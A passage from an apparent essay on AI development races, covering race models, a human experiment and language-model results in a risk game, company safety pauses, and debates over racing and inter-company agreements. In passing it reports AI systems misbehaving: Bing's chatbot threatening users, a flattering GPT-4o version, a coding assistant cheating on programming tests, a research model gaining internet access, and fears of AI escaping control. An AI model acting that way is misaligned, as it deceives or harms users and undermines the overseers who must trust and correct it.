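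Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. These figures are therefore not estimates of how real companies behave. The 7.5 points are how much the contest would have to matter to explain that speed. If the takeoff were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would explain it.

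The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one developer alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut the share they devote to capability only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three must devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they race harder and the chance falls only to 54%. Publishing every finding immediately would work as well as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Bostrom's worry that sharing makes the race closer applies to real releases, which come late and leave some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the published findings too.

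Two related models support the view that the market matters. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that races in which a small lead brings a larger chance of victory are usually at least as dangerous as others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. This is close to Miles's point that danger to themselves does not make racing developers careful.

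### An experiment with human players

All these results depend on assumptions about how developers choose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead had people play a race online. Of the 471 participants they recruited, 340 completed the experiment and 338 were included in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies, and each chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine.

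A player's earnings in each round, in units worth two pence, depended on both choices:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, and tied players received 50 each. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

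Suppose Ann plays Unsafe and Ben plays Safe in the first round of a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%. Ann earns 2.4 units and moves 1.5 steps, while Ben earns 0.6 units and moves one step. If both play Safe from then on, Ann wins with 110.4 units, including the prize. Her setback risk is one ninth of 60%, or 6.7%, so she can expect about 103 units. If she had also played Safe in the first round, they would have tied with 59 units each. Ben can restore the tie by playing Unsafe once, but then each can expect only 56 units.

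Even with a 90% maximum, Ann's single Unsafe move is worth 99 units to her if Ben never responds. With a 10% maximum there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who are always Unsafe can expect more (61 units each) than two players who are always Safe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected more Safe choices with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and expected each person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But from the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their taste for risk made no detectable difference.

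The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the researchers recruited the groups months apart and from different mixes of countries. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups' choices is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other traits.

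The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not registered in advance. The clearest pattern is that players matched their rivals. In the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis ignores what the player did in the first round. By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were more likely to choose it again. Leaders are often ahead because they play Unsafe a lot, so the effects of habit and position are hard to separate. The researchers themselves warn against reading these associations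 as causal, so "drives" is too strong a word.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. For three of Google's Gemini models, it was between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

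Despite the similar average, people's play varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. The best predictor of the next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. The researchers had expected this response in people but did not find it.

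It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Wording also had a large effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models respond to particular prompts than of how an AI system would run a company in a race.

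### Private setbacks and a shared disaster

In the experiment, a setback harms only the player who has it, whereas in Miles's race a trailing AGI developer that cut corners to catch up could bring disaster on everyone. Only a winner or tied player can have a setback, so someone who finishes behind keeps their round earnings however recklessly they played. A trailing player therefore risks little by making an Unsafe move, which may explain part of any tendency to take risks when behind.

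A shared disaster could make people more careful or less. Some might take more care if their recklessness could also ruin a stranger. Others might take less, because a player who shares the damage bears only part of the harm from its own risks, as Gan's developers do. Caution also protects a player less when a reckless rival can cause the disaster anyway. None of these motives is present when a setback affects only the player who took the risk.

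The game can show that people often take risks when they alone would bear the loss, and that they tend to match a rival who does so. Because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed, it does not show how much competition increased this risk-taking. To find out, researchers would need to compare the game with a version that has no rival, and with one in which either player's setback wipes out both players' earnings. Even then, they could not reproduce the stakes of AI development. The participants were playing for a bonus of at most £5, and the head of an AI company may weigh a risk to everyone's life quite differently.

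## Whether AI developers race in this way, and whether they should

Since 2023, real AI developers have faced similar choices in public, and their conduct supports much of Miles's argument. They have rushed out products, and the leading companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival does. But in 2026 two of them also held back on their own, which would not be expected in a simple race to the bottom. Whether governments should race is a separate dispute. The case for racing rests on the same uncertain premise as Miles's warning, that the first to build AGI gains a very large advantage.

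### Miles and Musk since 2017

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing, and it soon began threatening users. In Computerphile's *Bing Chat Behaving Badly* (2023), recorded on March 3 and released three weeks later, Miles blamed haste driven by competition. There is some evidence for this. A commenter on the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* reviewed Microsoft's launch presentation and found no sign of the kind of training that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Microsoft seemed to have relied on worked examples and a filter that caught obvious problems such as violence but missed stranger behaviour. The discussion also quotes a report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about rushing to integrate its technology.

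Bing's chatbot could not do much damage, however. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, argues in *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* that companies generally have incentives not to deploy particularly dangerous systems. It also doubts that the chatbot's threats came from any goals of its own. Microsoft was soon considering more limits on the product, so publicity had some of the effect of regulation. Publicity works for faults that users can see, but Miles worries more about hidden ones.

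By 2025 he had become blunter, telling Shapira in an interview that the people running AI companies think they are "building a god", see a double-digit chance that success would drive humanity extinct, and are doing it anyway. If he is right about their beliefs, explaining the danger to them will not stop the race. He also thought incentives were gradually making Anthropic more like OpenAI, although many of Anthropic's staff were resisting and had slowed the change.

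Miles still advised some people who worry about AI to work inside these companies. Shapira objected that a safety team makes a reckless project look responsible, because having one implies that the problem can be solved in the time available. Miles answered that a company without such people would be worse. He wanted them to be pleasant colleagues who say openly that nobody is close to knowing how to control a superintelligence and that the company should probably stop. He pointed out that aircraft makers employ people who can declare a plane unsafe, whereas an AI safety team that asked for five years of research would be overruled. His own example suggests that such a team could do little against determined management, though it might still warn the public.

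Musk has gone from warning about AI to competing in it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) reports his prediction that the company's next major model would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. A person can consistently want everyone to stop and refuse to stop alone, and Miles's argument is about that position. Musk's conduct is consistent with it, but also with wanting a pause because it would give a newcomer time to catch up.

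### Safety policies and pauses

Brundage once doubted that safety and performance were as opposed as the 2013 model assumes. He has since worked at OpenAI and now sees companies cutting corners. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that outside testers now get a few days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Better testing procedures could explain part of the change, but he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's coding assistant cheated on programming problems.

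Companies have also been accused of giving government testers less access than promised. Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* reports that Google promised in 2024 to let safety institutes test new models before release, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before giving the UK's AI Security Institute access. Sixty members of Parliament called this a "dangerous precedent". Google said it had kept its commitments.

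Brundage reports that the 2025 policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state that the company may relax its safeguards if other developers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires the company, before making such a change, to confirm that the risks have shifted, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

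Each clause is reasonable on its own, because a company's caution protects the world less once a rival has released a dangerous system. Together, though, the clauses mean that one careless developer could lower the standard at all the others, much as Miles feared. They are evidence that companies expect this pressure, which is weaker than evidence that they have given in to it.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is evidence against such a race. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) described a later, broader pause. It said that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It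 now trains such models without live internet access, can halt a job's output within 35 seconds through a central system, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic also delayed the general release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The company first gave it to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare defences.

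These episodes fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may slow down alone, better than the 2013 model. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than a month in total, and a company can often spare a few weeks. Anthropic's delay affected who could use a finished AI model, and a developer can withhold a model from the public while using it to build the next one. So the evidence supports a weaker version of Miles's claim, in which competition shortens the time companies spend on safety but a bad enough scare can still make them stop. A danger that gave no early warning would not cause such a pause.

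### Whether being first is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question Miles's first premise. Those who favour racing usually assume that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They seem to picture a particular level of capability at which the leader can overpower even a rival one level behind. Dominance may instead require a large gap in capability. Even if AI at level 30 can dominate a country with AI at level 15, it may not be able to dominate one with AI at level 29.

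A large lead is hard to keep. Catching up tends to cost less than pushing forward, partly because a follower can train its model on the leader's outputs. A rival state could also steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top level can stop the best-resourced state attackers. A country that feared falling too far behind might sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could protect its deterrent with decoys, dispersal and other countermeasures, so even a rival with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade it.

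The main reply is that AI may speed up AI research. If each generation of systems helps to build the next one faster, a lead of a few months could grow into a gap of many levels. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AI coding agents' work for AI companies may already show the early stages of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid acceleration would also make the systems harder to control, and that a country that loses control of them has no advantage over anyone. This casts doubt on the value of winning the race and makes Miles's fear of disaster more pressing.

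With several developers only months apart in late 2026, his first premise depends largely on whether that acceleration continues. A closer race may lower enmity, but it also shrinks the leader's margin, so in the 2013 model the effect on safety could go either way. Developers' beliefs about the race may matter more than the facts. Karl Mueller, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. Developers who wrongly believe that the winner takes everything will cut the same corners as they would if it were true.

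### The prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing

Some politicians and company leaders conclude that their own country must win. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Here, to defect is to race. They then change two of the payoffs:

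| What the two countries do | A country's payoff in the case for racing | Its payoff after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the original version, racing gets a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have got 3 each by both holding back.

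Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put a lower value on racing alone because a lead may not be decisive, and on a mutual race because it would be more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its owners want, the owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, a series of shocks could overwhelm society's institutions, or people could gradually hand power over to machines. Laws and treaties that might prevent these outcomes take time to develop.

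Haste also undermines safety research. Researchers do need powerful systems to study and to help with the work, as supporters of racing point out, but if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation before the next one arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk falling behind by stopping when a test fails.

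Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with the new payoffs. This is true only of strict dominance, because a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better whenever its rival races. If a country can't influence its rival and sees any chance that the rival will race, racing is still the better choice under the revised payoffs.

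Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore depends on whether holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and they argue that it does. Suppose the rival is sure to race if the country does. Under the revised payoffs, holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival races anyway is below two thirds. Under the original payoffs, that chance would have to be below one third. They caution that only the order of the payoffs means much, so these thresholds are illustrations. They also leave open whether a mutual race might be worse than losing, since it could end in human extinction. If a mutual race is worse, a country should hold back even when its rival is certain to race.

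Much therefore depends on how likely China is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no AGI race between governments in 2025, since states were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models were available to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues similarly found that China was not clearly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They added that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. Miles told Shapira that people who cite a race with China had not checked China's actual policy, though he was unsure how far this still held. This is all consistent with his 2017 argument, because companies can race for customers and prestige even when their governments are not racing.

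Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a subtler case for racing. He argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of that lead for the extra work needed to get safety right. The 2013 model partly supports him, since a leader with a larger margin chooses a higher safety level. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They say the current government has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the right goals. They also worry that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. Another difficulty is that a country has to race to build such a lead, and its rival can race too.

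### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, defends speed on different grounds. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. States cannot count a rival's algorithms as they count its missiles, so they may assume the worst and strike early. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood little about each other's intentions and faced repeated crises. Faster development would shorten the uncertainty if governments could track one another's progress, for example through published test results and computing power use. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

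Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a clash before anyone can intervene. A state might also attack because it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. AI could escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. The Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, but the balance in AI could change within weeks.

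The two disagree more about how a race affects openness than about openness itself. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and competition makes that worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, openness does help, but by letting developers slow down together. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Progress since she wrote has been much closer to Brundage's timetable, so the period of uncertainty that she worries will be long may be short even without deliberate acceleration. Her argument is also about war between states that control their AI, so it does little to answer Miles, who worries mainly about a system that nobody controls.

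Rendall and colleagues combine these dangers, arguing that a country that races could lose, provoke a war, or help create a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control. They accept Kreps's point that AI might reduce misunderstandings, but think a race would also encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and would heighten tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their paper is more a fuller statement of that case than independent support for it. They recommend that governments share methods for keeping AI under control even with rivals, just as the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

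### Agreements between companies

If developers cut corners because they cannot trust one another, an agreement could help all of them. Miles told Shapira he would support an international treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence if it were properly enforced and included a clear test for when to resume, though he feared politics would distort it. In the meantime, he wanted Anthropic to tell governments openly that it was competing only because others were, and that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

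Protesters in San Francisco have made this idea a demand. Sloan's *Stop AI march* describes them walking from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's and asking the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing if every other major developer credibly does the same. A company could make this promise without fear of stopping alone, because it wouldn't have to pause while its rivals kept going. The hard part is checking that the others have stopped. In June 2026, according to Dispatches, Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a 2025 statement in which a broader group of public figures, including five Nobel laureates, had already gone further. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports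 it.

An agreement among companies to slow down faces a legal obstacle that a treaty among states does not. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both can be right, since a company can improve its own tests without permission, while a promise to pause if its rivals do is much closer to the kind of agreement that competition law forbids.

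On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slower development as evidence of a conspiracy. Speaking in favour of a slowdown is very different from agreeing to one, and the companies were still releasing models and competing for customers. But even a weak case may make company lawyers wary of the conditional promises that the protesters want. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose what they call an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would jointly enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Because governments would be members, the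 companies' cooperation would have public authority, which a private pact to slow down would lack.
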